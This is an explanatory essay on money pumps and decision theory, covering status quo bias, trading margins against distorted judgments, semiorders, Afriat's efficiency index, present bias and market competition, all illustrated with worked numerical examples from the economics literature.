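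### Can we say whether the agent is better off?

Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that illustrates Mandler's objection that we can't judge welfare when preferences change. An automatic scheme enrolls Mary in a cheap health plan called Bronze, which she prefers and has no interest in leaving. If she would have been just as happy with a more generous plan had the scheme enrolled her in that one, we can't tell from her preferences which plan is better for her.

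With Masatlioglu and Ok's model, we can reply by asking what Mary would choose if she had no plan yet, and using the utility function behind that choice as the standard. The model can also be tested, because it follows from conditions on choices that an experimenter can check. For example, a holding that is clearly worse than all the alternatives should not affect the choice between them. Someone whose only other option is homelessness should choose between jobs in Boston and San Diego as if she had no default. Masatlioglu and Ok cite an experiment in which 75% to 85% of subjects satisfied this condition, depending on the treatment.

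The reply doesn't work as well for loss aversion, because that model cannot represent a choice without a reference point. Treating owning nothing as neutral can go wrong, as an example from Masatlioglu and Ok shows. In their example, losses count twice as much as gains, a mug gained counts as 1, and a gain of m dollars counts as m^0.8. Someone who owns nothing chooses a mug and $100 over $103 without a mug. Once she has them, losing the mug counts as 2 and gaining another $3 counts as 3^0.8, or about 2.41, so she would trade the mug for $3 and end up with the $103 she rejected.

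She would even sell the mug for $2.50, which counts as about 2.08, and finish with $102.50 after turning down $103. Nobody has pumped her in the strict sense, because she began with nothing and has gained by trading. But her loss aversion hasn't prevented her from ending up with less than she could have had for free.

Mandler could also question why choices made without a default should have special authority. If the collector can't say whether the coronation scene is better than her portrait, adding up the scores may just be her way of choosing when she has to take one of them. In that case, she makes no mistake by refusing to swap, even though the coronation scene has the higher total. In *Status quo bias, rationality, and conservatism about value*, Nebel (2015) argues that theories that judge rationality by a person's own attitudes can't plausibly condemn status quo bias. If he is right,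 we can't assume that she would do better without the bias.

Incomplete preferences and preferences that change with possessions may be more alike than they seem. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, starts with a complete preference ranking for each status quo. He assumes that an agent who likes one option at least as much as another before owning it will strictly prefer it once the agent owns it. From this and other assumptions, he derives an underlying incomplete preference like that of Bewley's agent, with its set of probability estimates. His model also covers cases that Bewley's left open, such as how to choose among several options that all beat the status quo.

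Mandler's objection is strongest for options that the agent ranks differently depending on what it owns, such as Mary's health plans. But we can still recognize a money pump. If an agent prefers more to less whatever it owns, then x− is worse than x on all of its rankings, and we don't need to decide which ranking is right to say that an exploiter who moved the agent from x to x− made it worse off.

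## How large a trading margin protects a nearly coherent agent?

Loss aversion works like a margin added to every trade, but it didn't stop the dean's six-feature contracts. An agent could instead set a trading margin deliberately and refuse any trade whose perceived gain doesn't exceed it. How large the margin must be depends on how far the agent's judgments are from coherent ones.

### A utility function with errors

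Suppose every option x has a true value u(x), in dollars. The agent doesn't know these values. It has only an impression of how much it would gain by trading x for y:

g(x, y) = u(y) − u(x) + d(x, y)

The distortion d(x, y) is the error in that impression, and its size is at most ε. The agent is nearly coherent if ε is small. If a trade carries a fee f, the agent accepts when g(x, y) − f exceeds its margin, m.

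A margin of ε is enough to stop every pump, even if the agent has no foresight or memory. The agent's true gain from a trade, after the fee, is g − f − d. It accepts only if g − f is greater than ε, and d is at most ε, so every trade it accepts makes it better off. No series of such trades can therefore return it to its starting point with less money.

The proof also shows a limit on the gains the agent forgoes. The distortion lowers a trade's perceived gain by at most ε, so a trade with a true gain of more than 2ε after the fee still appears to gain more than ε, and the agent accepts it. The agent may refuse trades with true gains of up to 2ε.

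### The average error around a cycle

A smaller margin will do if the aim is only to stop cycles. When an agent trades through n options and back to the first, the true values cancel, so the perceived gains add up to the total distortion around the cycle, D. The agent accepts all n trades only if each perceived gain, after its fee, is greater than m. Adding up these conditions gives:

total fees < D − n × m

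If m is at least D/n, the right-hand side is zero or less, and the exploiter can't make a profit. The agent is therefore safe if its margin equals m\*, the largest average distortion around any cycle. This is never more than ε, because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it.

Suppose A, B and C are truly worth $100, $101 and $102. The agent judges every swap correctly except giving up C for A, which it overvalues by $3. Each swap costs 50 cents.

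| Swap | True gain | Distortion | Perceived gain | Perceived gain after fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | +$1 | $0 | +$1 | +$0.50 |
| B for C | +$1 | $0 | +$1 | +$0.50 |
| C for A | −$2 | +$3 | +$1 | +$0.50 |

Without a margin, the agent accepts all three swaps and loses $1.50 a lap. Its largest error is $3, but the average around the cycle is only $1. With a margin of $1, the agent refuses every swap in the table and stays at A. It misses the chance to get C, which is worth $2 more (or $1 more after two fees), but only once, whereas the pump could have run forever. The agent stays at A only if it makes the same mistake in reverse and undervalues a direct swap of A for C by $3. Otherwise it would accept that swap.

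A margin of 50 cents would have been enough at these fees, but the agent can't rely on it because the exploiter could charge a penny instead.

An exploiter could also pay the agent to make some of the swaps. Suppose the agent perceives gains of $0.20, $0.20 and $2.60 from three swaps. A margin of $0.20 stops an exploiter who only charges fees, because the agent refuses the two swaps with small gains. But if he pays the agent $0.01 for each of those, the agent accepts, and he can then charge $2.35 for the third. With a margin of $1, he would have to pay more than $0.80 for each of the first two swaps and could charge less than $1.60 for the third, so he would lose money.

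### What the smaller margin leaves open

A margin of m\* doesn't guarantee that each trade is a true improvement. Suppose A is really worth $101.50, and everything else is as before. An agent that holds C now perceives a gain of $2.50 from swapping it for A. It pays the 50-cent fee and ends up $1 worse off.

This isn't a money pump, because the agent doesn't get C back. Unless someone pays it to trade, an agent with this margin never returns to an option it has held, so with n options it makes at most n − 1 trades. It loses less than ε − m\* in true value on each trade. To avoid even these losses, the agent needs the full margin of ε.

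The smaller margin is easier to work out, however. Since the true values cancel around a cycle, the agent can find m\* by adding up its own impressions. Listing every cycle would soon become impossible. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, calculates that 25 observed purchases can form more than a trillion potential cycles of length ten. But the agent doesn't have to list them, because a 1978 algorithm by Richard Karp finds the most extreme cycle average without doing so. Economists have adapted it to find the worst money pump in a shopper's purchases.

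The agent can't find ε in the same way. Its impressions in the table would be the same if A, B and C were all worth $100 and it overvalued each of the three swaps by $1, but ε would then be $1 instead of $3. If the agent's error on each swap is the opposite of its error on the reverse swap, m\* is the smallest ε that fits its impressions. The agent can therefore calculate the minimum ε, but it needs other evidence, such as how its trades turn out, to know how large ε could be.

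Both margins also assume that the agent's errors have a limit, which matters because the exploiter will look for the trades she misjudges most. The errors of the candidate with diminishing sensitivity have no limit. Each of the dean's six-feature swaps seemed to her a gain of about 0.53, so a margin of 1 would stop her from accepting it. But she values changes by their square roots, so if the dean multiplies all the changes by 100, each swap seems to her a gain of about 5.3. As long as he can make the changes larger, no fixed margin protects her.

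### Thresholds and semiorders

An agent may have something like a margin because it can't notice small differences. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, Luce (1956) argued that people can't discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, so their indifference need not be transitive. His example was a series of cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a drinker is indifferent between any two neighboring cups. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between unsweetened coffee and very sweet coffee.

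A semiorder describes such preferences. In its simplest form, every option has a utility, and the agent strictly prefers x to y when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, δ:

x ≻ y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

Strict preference is transitive here. If x beats y by more than δ and y beats z by more than δ, then x beats z by more than 2δ. Indifference isn't transitive, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

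An agent with these preferences is safe if it trades only for what it strictly prefers, since each trade raises its utility by more than δ. If it also accepts swaps between options it can't tell apart, an exploiter can lower its utility through a series of small losses. Suppose the threshold is $1, and a dealer offers the agent a series of items, each worth 90 cents less than the one before. The agent notices no difference and accepts each swap. After ten swaps it has lost $9 in value and strictly prefers the original item. It will pay almost $8 to get it back, and the dealer can start again.

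The agent can still accept some unclear swaps. *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski, 2016) proves that if a series contains at least as many clear improvements as unclear swaps, the agent truly prefers what it ends with to what it started with. Each clear improvement gains more than δ, while each unclear swap loses at most δ. So the agent could safely accept one unclear swap for every clear improvement it has already made, as long as it kept count.

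An agent with distorted judgments and a margin of ε doesn't necessarily have a semiorder. Suppose ε is $3, B is worth 50 cents more than A, and C is worth 50 cents more than B. The agent may overvalue the swaps of A for B and B for C by $3 each and accept both, yet undervalue the direct swap of A for C by $3 and refuse it. Its accepted trades are then not transitive, but they never form a cycle, which is all the proof requires.

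### How large are people's thresholds?

Economists have a measure of consistency that can serve as an estimate of such thresholds. In an example from Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, a shopper chooses between two goods at changing prices. Call them apples and oranges:

| | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | She buys | She pays | The other week's basket would cost |
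|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 oranges | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 orange | $5 | $4 |

Each week she passes up the cheaper basket, so she seems to prefer each basket to the other. A dealer who knows her habits can sell her the basket she wants and buy the other one. He makes $1 each week and ends with the same stock of fruit he started with.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how far such choices are from maximizing a utility function. It is the fraction to which we would have to shrink the shopper's budgets before her choices stopped contradicting each other. At 80% of her budget, or $4, she could only just have afforded the other basket, so her index is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper has an index of 1.

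Dziewulski (2020), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, shows that the index is equivalent to a just-noticeable difference, the smallest difference that lets someone tell two options apart. The threshold here is a ratio, λ, and a basket λ times as large as another is always noticeably better. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the shopper bought x when she could have afforded λ times as much of everything in y. Since she didn't choose that larger basket, it wasn't noticeably better than x.
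2. The larger basket is noticeably better than y, so x must truly be better than y.
3. A single true ranking can explain her purchases as long as these conclusions never form a cycle.
4. She could afford λ times y exactly when y cost at most 1/λ of what she spent. Raising the threshold to λ therefore has the same effect as shrinking her budgets to 1/λ.

The shopper's threshold is 1/0.8, or 1.25. Her purchases make sense if she can't reliably tell that one basket is better than another unless it is about 25% larger.

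A 2018 working paper of the same title by Dziewulski applied this to an experiment by Choi and colleagues, in which 1,182 Dutch adults each made 25 choices about dividing money between two risky assets. About 80% of them made choices that no sensible utility function could explain. The median threshold was 7.5%, but the mean was 18%, and a tenth of subjects had thresholds of at least 48%. Dziewulski's earlier paper found a median threshold of about 7% in grocery data from 396 American households with inconsistent purchases.

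The two estimates use slightly different tests. Afriat's index requires only one link in each cycle to fail, just as a margin does against an exploiter who never pays the agent to trade. The earlier paper assumes a semiorder and limits an average around the cycle, as m\* does.

A threshold prevents losses only when the agent responds to an unclear comparison by keeping what it has, so these thresholds don't show that people are protected from pumps. The shopper has a threshold of 25%, and the dealer still makes money from her. She starts each week with no basket, so when neither basket is noticeably better, she has nothing to keep and may pick the one that costs more.

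Economists also disagree about what the index measures. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a low score as overspending, meaning the consumer could have reached the same utility for less money. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, questions the common reading of the index as wasted income and shows that someone with less stable preferences can get a better score. The 7% figure is therefore the threshold that would explain the choices if imperfect perception were the only cause, not a measurement of perception.

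The total a dealer could extract has a firmer interpretation, because Lanier and colleagues prove that it equals the smallest amount of utility, measured in money, that the consumer could be wasting under any well-behaved utility function. Like m\*, this is only a minimum. With enough data, they can recover the consumer's actual utility function if it is one of those that give this minimum. This is the case, for example, when she responds perfectly to out-of-date prices, provided they vary in the same way as the real ones.

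### Buying and selling prices for bets

A margin can also protect someone whose probabilities don't add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 55% and the chance of no rain is 50%. She will pay up to 55 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and up to 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell her both for almost $1.05. Exactly one ticket will pay $1, so she loses almost 5 cents whatever the weather.

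Her error is 5 cents across two tickets, or 2.5 cents each. If she takes that much off her buying prices and adds it to her selling prices, she gets a spread like a currency dealer's:

| Ticket | Buys for at most | Sells for at least |
|---|---|---|
| $1 if it rains | 52.5 cents | 57.5 cents |
| $1 if it doesn't rain | 47.5 cents | 52.5 cents |

The most she will pay for both tickets is now $1. No other combination of bets at these prices can guarantee her a loss either. If the chance of rain were 52.5%, every bet she accepts would at least break even on average. A combination that lost money whether or not it rained would also lose money on average, so she can't have accepted one.

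In the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, prices like these define what an agent believes. Its lower probability for rain is the most it will pay for the $1 ticket, and its upper probability is the least it will sell one for. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) instead defines lower probability by comparison with a lottery. The chance of rain is at least p if the agent likes a bet that wins a prize if it rains at least as much as a lottery that offers the same prize with a known chance of p.

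The spread protects the forecaster's money without making her consistent. She won't sell a no-rain ticket for 50 cents, because her selling price is 52.5 cents, but she will buy a rain ticket for 50 cents. These are the same bet, because each gains her 50 cents if it rains and loses her 50 cents if it doesn't. Adam Elga has pointed out that a spread can even lead an agent to refuse each of two bets that together guarantee a profit.

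Nau also covers agents that are unsure of their values. Like Bewley's agent, they need every member of a set to agree, but each member pairs a probability distribution with a utility function. Nau suggests an agent's limited powers of discrimination as one reason to allow for this.

### Must a strict preference be worth paying for?

The agent with a $1 margin seems to break Gustafsson's rule that an agent will always pay some amount to get what it strictly prefers. It perceives a $1 gain in swapping A for B, but it won't swap even for free.

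If any perceived gain counts as a preference, the agent still has cyclic preferences but refuses to act on them. The margin then keeps the agent from choosing what it prefers, as a resolute agent's plan does, and Gustafsson would call the refusal irrational for the same reason he rejects resolute choice.

We could instead say that the agent prefers B to A only if the perceived gain exceeds the margin. Gustafsson's rule then holds. If the perceived gain is $1.40 and the margin is $1, the agent will pay any fee below 40 cents. The cycle also disappears, because the agent no longer has a preference between any two of A, B and C. It has gaps in its preferences rather than indifference, since an indifferent agent would prefer A to B if A were a few cents better, and this agent wouldn't. The agent has given up completeness to keep its preferences free of cycles, and it avoids the pumps that work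 on gaps because it keeps what it has when it has no preference.

This second description fits best when the agent knows that its impressions may be wrong by as much as ε. A perceived gain of less than ε could be entirely error. The trade is an improvement under every possible correction only if the gain is larger than ε. Bewley's agent applies the same test to its set of probabilities. The smaller margin is harder to defend this way, because an agent that uses it will sometimes accept a trade that its own doubts give it reason to refuse. If the agent knows which of its impressions is wrong, it would do better to correct that one. In the example, correcting the $3 error would let it move from A to C, while the margin leaves it at A.

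One can also deny Gustafsson's rule by saying that some preferences are too weak to be worth even a small chance of a payment. *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump*, a short forum post, defends this view by pointing out that nobody can run a lottery with an arbitrarily small chance of winning, so even the smallest possible charge might be too much. The post concedes that such an agent would be almost indistinguishable from one indifferent between all three options. But this agent would still trade around the cycle for free, whereas the agent with a $1 margin never leaves A.

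## Does knowing that one's preferences will change protect against exploitation?

A trading margin guards an agent against errors in its own judgments. Another kind of agent makes no such errors, and its preferences have no cycles or gaps at any given moment, but they change over time. A dealer can charge this agent for a swap today and charge it again later to undo the swap, and the agent will gladly pay both times.

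### Why people abandon their plans

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who plans how to spread his consumption over the coming years and can revise the plan later. Although his circumstances turn out exactly as he expected, he will usually abandon the plan, because the weight he gives to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is. If he looks forward to champagne on September 26 only because it is his birthday, he will care about it equally all year. If he also cares less about things that are far off, the champagne will matter more to him as the day approaches.

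Strotz proved that such a person keeps to his plans only if he discounts the future at a constant rate. Suppose each day of delay multiplies a pleasure's weight by 0.99. A pleasure on day 11 then counts 99% as much as the same pleasure on day 10, whether he compares them on day 0 or on day 10. If he discounts in any other way, the relative weight of some dates changes as they come closer, so he may change his mind.

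People seem to give extra weight to the present. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), call this present bias, and they represent it with a formula that Phelps and Pollak proposed in 1968:

Value on day t = u(t) + β × [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]

Here u(t) is the person's utility on day t, δ is a constant discount factor, and β is an extra discount factor on all future utility. If β is 1, she discounts at a constant rate and is time-consistent, but if it is below 1, she is present-biased.

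### Paying to swap and paying to swap back

Suppose a saver with β = 0.8 and δ = 1 has a claim to $100 on day 10. A dealer offers to exchange it for a claim to $110 on day 11.

| When she compares them | $100 on day 10 | $110 on day 11 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 80 | 88 | The $110 |
| Day 10 | 100 | 88 | The $100 |

If she is naive, she expects to keep preferring the $110. She pays the dealer $1 on day 0 to make the swap and another $1 on day 10 to reverse it. She ends with $100, minus the $2 in fees. The dealer could have charged her almost $8 for the first swap and almost $12 for the second, for a total of nearly $20.

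She has lost whichever day's preferences are the right ones, because on both days she would rather have had the $100 without paying any fees. Status quo maintenance doesn't help her, because each swap gets her something she strictly prefers at the time. A resolute saver would refuse the second swap and collect the $110.

If she is sophisticated, she knows on day 0 what she will want on day 10. She sees that the first swap would cost her $1 and still leave her with the $100, so she refuses it. But she would pay up to $8 for a swap she couldn't reverse. This isn't a money pump, because even at that price she ends up with $102, more than her original claim was worth.

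Foresight doesn't always protect her, however. Suppose she starts with the $110 claim, and the dealer plans to offer her $100 for it on day 10. On day 0, he asks for $1 to stay away. She predicts that if she refuses, she will sell him the claim on day 10. She now values the $100 at 80 and the claim at 88, so she pays, although she could have kept the claim for free by turning him down on day 10. As in the Upfront Money Pump, she pays because she correctly predicts her own later choice. The trick works only if she has no other way of making sure she keeps the claim and the dealer's promise to stay away would prevent the sale. If other people will also offer her $100 on day 10, she gains nothing by paying the dealer to stay away.

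She might pay a bank the same dollar to lock the claim away, and few people would say the bank was exploiting her. Strotz thought buying such commitments was rational, and he found many examples of it. People join savings clubs that pay poor interest, and he had his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people don't commit themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will arise. For the same reason, they pay to keep their options open.

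Changing preferences don't always lead to a changed plan. If the later payment were above $125, the saver would prefer it on both days, and no one could charge her to swap back. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* finds that when people's tastes change, not revising their plans makes them less vulnerable to sure-loss schemes.

### When foresight makes things worse

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare naive and sophisticated people in two examples about a cinema that shows a mediocre film, a good one, a great one and the best one on four successive Saturdays. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the viewer, and present-biased viewers have a β of 0.5. In the first example, the viewer has to miss one film to write a report, which brings the same reward whenever she writes it. In the second, she has a coupon for only one film.

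| Viewer | Film she misses for the report | Film she sees with the coupon |
|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | Mediocre (3) | Best (13) |
| Naive | Best (13) | Great (8) |
| Sophisticated | Good (5) | Mediocre (3) |

Foresight helps with the report. On the first Saturday, the naive viewer puts it off because missing a film worth 3 now feels worse than missing one worth 5 next week, which feels like a loss of only 2.5. She does the same on the second and third Saturdays, so she has to miss the best film. The sophisticated viewer knows that she would put the report off again on the third Saturday. On the second, she therefore compares missing the good film, a loss of 5, with missing the best one, which feels like a loss of 6.5, and writes the report that day.

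With the coupon, foresight makes the viewer worse off. The sophisticated viewer knows she would use it on the great film on the third Saturday, since 8 is more than half of 13. On the second Saturday, the great film would be worth only 4 to her, so she would take the good film, worth 5, instead. On the first Saturday, waiting would therefore get her the good film, which is worth 2.5 to her then, so she takes the mediocre one, worth 3. The naive viewer wrongly believes she will hold out for the best film, so she keeps waiting until the third Saturday and sees the great one.

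The sophisticated viewer does badly here because she knows she can't rely on her later self, not because anyone exploits her. On the first Saturday, she values the best film at 6.5 and would give up the mediocre one if she could commit herself to waiting.

O'Donoghue and Rabin also show that even a slight bias can do severe harm. Suppose β is 0.95 and an unpleasant task gets 5% harder every week for a year. A naive person always slightly prefers to leave it until next week, because 0.95 × 1.05 is just under 1. She ends up doing it when it is more than twelve times as hard. A sophisticated person does it in the first or second week. If a treat gets 5% better every week instead, the sophisticated person takes it in the first week and the naive person one week before the end. In their model, a slight bias can severely harm only naive people when the unpleasant part comes first, and only sophisticated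 people when the reward comes first.

A sophisticated person can be better off than a naive one even when rewards come first. If a later treat is very tempting but its delayed harm outweighs the pleasure, she may avoid it by taking something harmless earlier, while a naive person waits and takes the harmful treat.

### Knowing only part of one's bias

A person may know that she is present-biased but underestimate how much. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention this possibility in their 1999 article and return to it in *Choice and Procrastination* (2001). We can model such a person with a second number, β̂, for the bias she expects to have later. A sophisticated person's β̂ equals her β, a naive person's is 1, and a partly naive person's lies in between.

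Suppose the saver's true β is 0.8 and the dealer charges $1 for each swap. She falls for his scheme if she expects to keep the $110 claim on day 10, which requires $110 × β̂ to be more than $99. So she is safe if her β̂ is 0.9 or less, which means she only has to foresee half of her bias.

But the dealer can choose different amounts. Suppose her β̂ is 0.82, so that she foresees nine-tenths of her bias, and he offers $122 on day 11 for her $100 claim. She predicts that on day 10 the later payment will be worth $100.04 to her (0.82 × $122), so she expects to keep it. It will actually be worth $97.60 (0.8 × $122), so she will swap back. The dealer can charge almost $17.60 for the first swap and almost $2.40 for the second, for a total of nearly $20 again.

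The same scheme works whenever β̂ is larger than β, because the dealer can always find a payment that she expects to wait for but won't. Greater self-knowledge leaves him fewer amounts to choose from, but it doesn't reduce the most he can take with one claim. He also has to measure her biases more precisely, and if he can't, he will often pick the wrong amount.

### How well do people know their own bias?

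Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, had 100 people choose how many dull transcription tasks to do at various wages. Over seven weeks, participants chose for both the same day and later dates, and predicted what they would choose when those dates came. They chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the same day than for any future date, which implies a β of about 0.83. Their predictions accounted for only 9–18% of this bias. Even at the top of that range, someone with a β of 0.83 would expect it to be about 0.97, so the dealer could still easily exploit the saver.

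Fedyk also found that participants in a laboratory experiment had almost no awareness of their own present bias but expected other participants to be biased. If that is typical, a dealer may predict a customer's choices better than she can. The finding also suggests an easy precaution, which is to ask what most people in the same position would end up doing and to plan on the assumption that one will do the same.

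More recent evidence suggests greater self-knowledge. In a three-day online experiment, Cerrone and colleagues (2026) analyzed the choices of 80 participants. People chose 14% fewer tasks when they had to do them the same day, and they had predicted a difference of 10%. In the main estimate, their β for work was 0.70 and they expected it to be 0.80, so they foresaw about two-thirds of the bias. But neither the gap between 0.70 and 0.80 nor the gap between 0.80 and 1 is statistically significant, so the result is compatible with both full awareness and no awareness.

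All three experiments measured bias about work. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) found very little time inconsistency in choices about money and considerably more in choices about effort. Cerrone and colleagues estimated a β of 0.95 for money, which they couldn't distinguish from 1. The saver with a β of 0.8 for dollars is therefore unusual, and a real dealer would do better to trade in chores. He could use an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which almost everyone asked in February would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15. When April 1 comes, most people would be inclined to put the work off until April 15.

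### Does competition protect people who don't know themselves?

A naive person may still be safe if many dealers compete for her business. *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives an example in which a consumer starts with 3 units for the first day, 2 for the second and 1 for the third. Her utility each day is the logarithm of what she consumes, and her β is 0.5.

On the first day, she gives the second and third days equal weight, so she wants to consume the same amount on both. On the second day, she wants to consume twice as much that day as on the third. She is naive and doesn't foresee the change. If she meets only one dealer each day, he can offer a trade that she barely accepts and keep the difference. If dealers compete, they have to offer her better terms.

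| Her consumption on days 1, 2 and 3 | One dealer a day | Competing dealers |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

With one dealer a day, she ends up with less on all three days. With competing dealers, she makes a pointless trade and reverses it, but loses nothing. Competition lets her exchange one unit on any day for one unit on any other, so she always has six units in total and can't end up with less on every day.

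A sophisticated consumer would be safe even with one dealer a day. She knows that her second-day self will insist on consuming twice as much as her third-day self. Laibson shows that, among plans that meet this condition, the cheapest one she would accept is the one she already has, so the dealer can't profit. Her second-day self would also have no reason to change that plan, so she has no later trade to fear, unlike the saver with the $110 claim, who would pay to prevent one.

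Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove more generally, in *Safety in Markets*, that no consumer in a competitive equilibrium makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with. This holds for any beliefs consumers have about their own future behavior, even mistaken ones, and for any time-separable preferences, meaning that the value of consumption on one day doesn't depend on consumption on other days.

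This works only under thorough competition, where everyone can trade at the same market prices and no dealer has enough power to set his own. Laibson illustrates the difference with someone who mistakenly believes that eating an apple will save his life. He would pay $10 million for one, but he pays the ordinary price because every seller charges it. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him far more.

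Trading must also be free. An earlier version of the paper by Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trades have costs, sure-loss schemes are plausible only for agents with wrong beliefs about their future behavior. In the day-10 example, suppose the $100 and $110 claims have the same market price, and each swap costs a dealer $1 to process. Competition can't push his fee below $1, so the naive saver still loses $2 on two swaps, although nobody makes a profit. The sophisticated saver loses nothing because she refuses the first swap.

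Even perfect competition prevents only sure losses. In another of Laibson's examples, a sophisticated consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days and trades to end up with 3, 2 and 1. This isn't a money pump, because she still has six units and has more on the first day. But all three of her selves would have preferred the original plan. Her first-day self values that plan at about 1.47 and the new one at about 1.45.

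She trades anyway because she can't have the original plan. If she left it alone on the first day, her second-day self would move consumption from the third day to the second, leaving about 2.33 for the second day and 1.17 for the third. Her first-day self values that result at only 1.42, so she consumes more on the first day. Every self would be better off if she couldn't trade at all. A binding contract could also solve the problem, but only if she knew she needed one and nobody was allowed to offer her a way out later. Laibson adds that irreversible contracts are risky when the buyer might have made a mistake.

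Sellers can also compete by designing contracts around customers' mistakes, for example by selling printers cheaply and charging a lot for ink.

### Keeping what one has to avoid temptation

Someone who expects temptation may not need to buy a commitment if she can keep what she has. Barokas (2021), in *Self-Control Preferences and Status-Quo Bias*, uses this idea to explain why people favor the status quo. In his model, choosing from a set of options can take unpleasant self-control, and a person who keeps the status quo avoids having to choose.

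Suppose a woman has brought a packed lunch worth 5 to her. A café sells a salad worth 6 to her, but it also sells a cake, and the effort of resisting the cake would lower the value of her visit by 2. Going to the café is therefore worth only 4, so she eats her packed lunch. If the café sold only the salad, she would go.

Masatlioglu and Ok's 2005 model can't explain this pattern. In their model, if an agent would give up the lunch for the salad, adding a cake to the offer can't make the agent keep the lunch. Barokas proves that neither model is a special case of the other, since theirs also allows some choices that his rules out.

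His model also protects the agent from money pumps. Suppose she gives up what she holds, s, to choose from a set A, and picks x. The argument has three steps:

1. She prefers facing A to keeping s, or she would have kept s.
2. She likes getting x on its own at least as much as facing A, because the other options in A can only tempt her.
3. So she prefers x on its own to s on its own.

Barokas assumes that the agent's ranking of sets of options, including sets with only one option, is complete and transitive. Each trade she accepts therefore moves her up a fixed ranking, so no series of trades can bring her back to s with less money.

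Unlike the saver with the $110 claim, she can avoid the temptation without paying anyone, just by declining to choose. Her protection depends on being able to do this. If a colleague put a slice of the cake on her desk, declining to go to the café would no longer spare her the effort of resisting it, and she might pay him to take it away.

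## What do these defenses cost in missed gains?

A woman who stays away from a café to avoid the cake also misses the salad. Every defense that works by refusing misses gains in this way, and an agent that never trades misses the most. Status quo maintenance misses a gain only when the current offer doesn't look like a gain. This can happen when the agent can't rank an offer that would lead to a better option, or when a gain comes in two parts.

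### A better contract behind an unranked one

Suppose the second candidate holds the research post (A) and can't rank it against the teaching post (B). The dean offers her B for A, and if she accepts, he will offer her a research post that pays $20 more (A+). Under status quo maintenance she turns down B and ends with A, though two swaps would have brought her A+, which she prefers. Elliott Thornley raised this case against the policy of Wentworth's committee, in which any member can veto a swap. If she tossed a coin over unranked offers instead, she would still refuse B and end with A half the time.

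Nobody has taken any money from her. But if she knew both offers were coming, she passed up a sure gain, so she isn't an opportunist.

To fix this, Thornley also applies his rule about rejected options to future options, so the agent never settles for something it likes less than an option it could still reach. The candidate could reach A+, so she rules out keeping A and accepts B. She may then keep B or swap it for A+, since she can't rank those two. Petersen's rule for whole plans also stops her from ending with A.

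Both rules need her to know about A+ in advance. If she has no idea that it is coming, Thornley compares her to someone who fails to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. If she thinks the offer is merely likely, the answer depends on how wide her gap is. Suppose that, as far as she can tell, B could be worth anything from $1,000 less than A to $1,000 more. Let q be the chance that the dean offers A+ once she has B, and suppose she would take it. In the worst case, the value of accepting B instead of keeping A is, in dollars:

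20q − 1,000(1 − q)

This is positive only if q is above about 98%. If q is lower, she can't rank the gamble against A, and keeping A isn't a mistake. So when the gap is wide and the sweetening is small, status quo maintenance misses a clear gain only if the later offer is almost certain.

### Two bets that can't lose together

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no perfectly rational agent answers the question "How likely is it?" with a range, such as 10% to 80%, because there is no acceptable rule for betting with one. He uses an example to show why people find ranges natural. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste, and you have to judge how likely it is that the next object will be toothpaste too.

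Suppose an agent has this range for rain tomorrow and cares only about money. It knows that it will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that its view of the weather won't change in between. The "dry bet" wins $15 if tomorrow is dry and loses $10 if it rains. The "rain bet" wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if tomorrow is dry. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

If the chance of rain is x, the dry bet is worth 15 − 25x dollars on average and the rain bet is worth 25x − 10. The dry bet is therefore worth taking below 60% and the rain bet above 40%. An agent with one exact probability always takes at least one of them. An agent with a range gets conflicting answers:

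| Chance of rain | Dry bet | Rain bet | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +$12.50 | −$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 80% | −$5 | +$10 | +$5 |

Neither bet beats doing nothing under every estimate. If Bewley's agent considers the bets one at a time and applies inertia, it declines both and misses the $5. The collector who refused two swaps of paintings missed an improvement in the same way.

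Elga claims that it is irrational to decline both bets, because taking both is better than taking neither whatever the weather. He doesn't claim that a rational agent must take both, since someone who is confident of rain would rather take the rain bet alone. He admits that he has no further argument against declining both. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that the usual ban on choosing a dominated option doesn't rule this out, because the agent never faces a single choice between both bets and neither.

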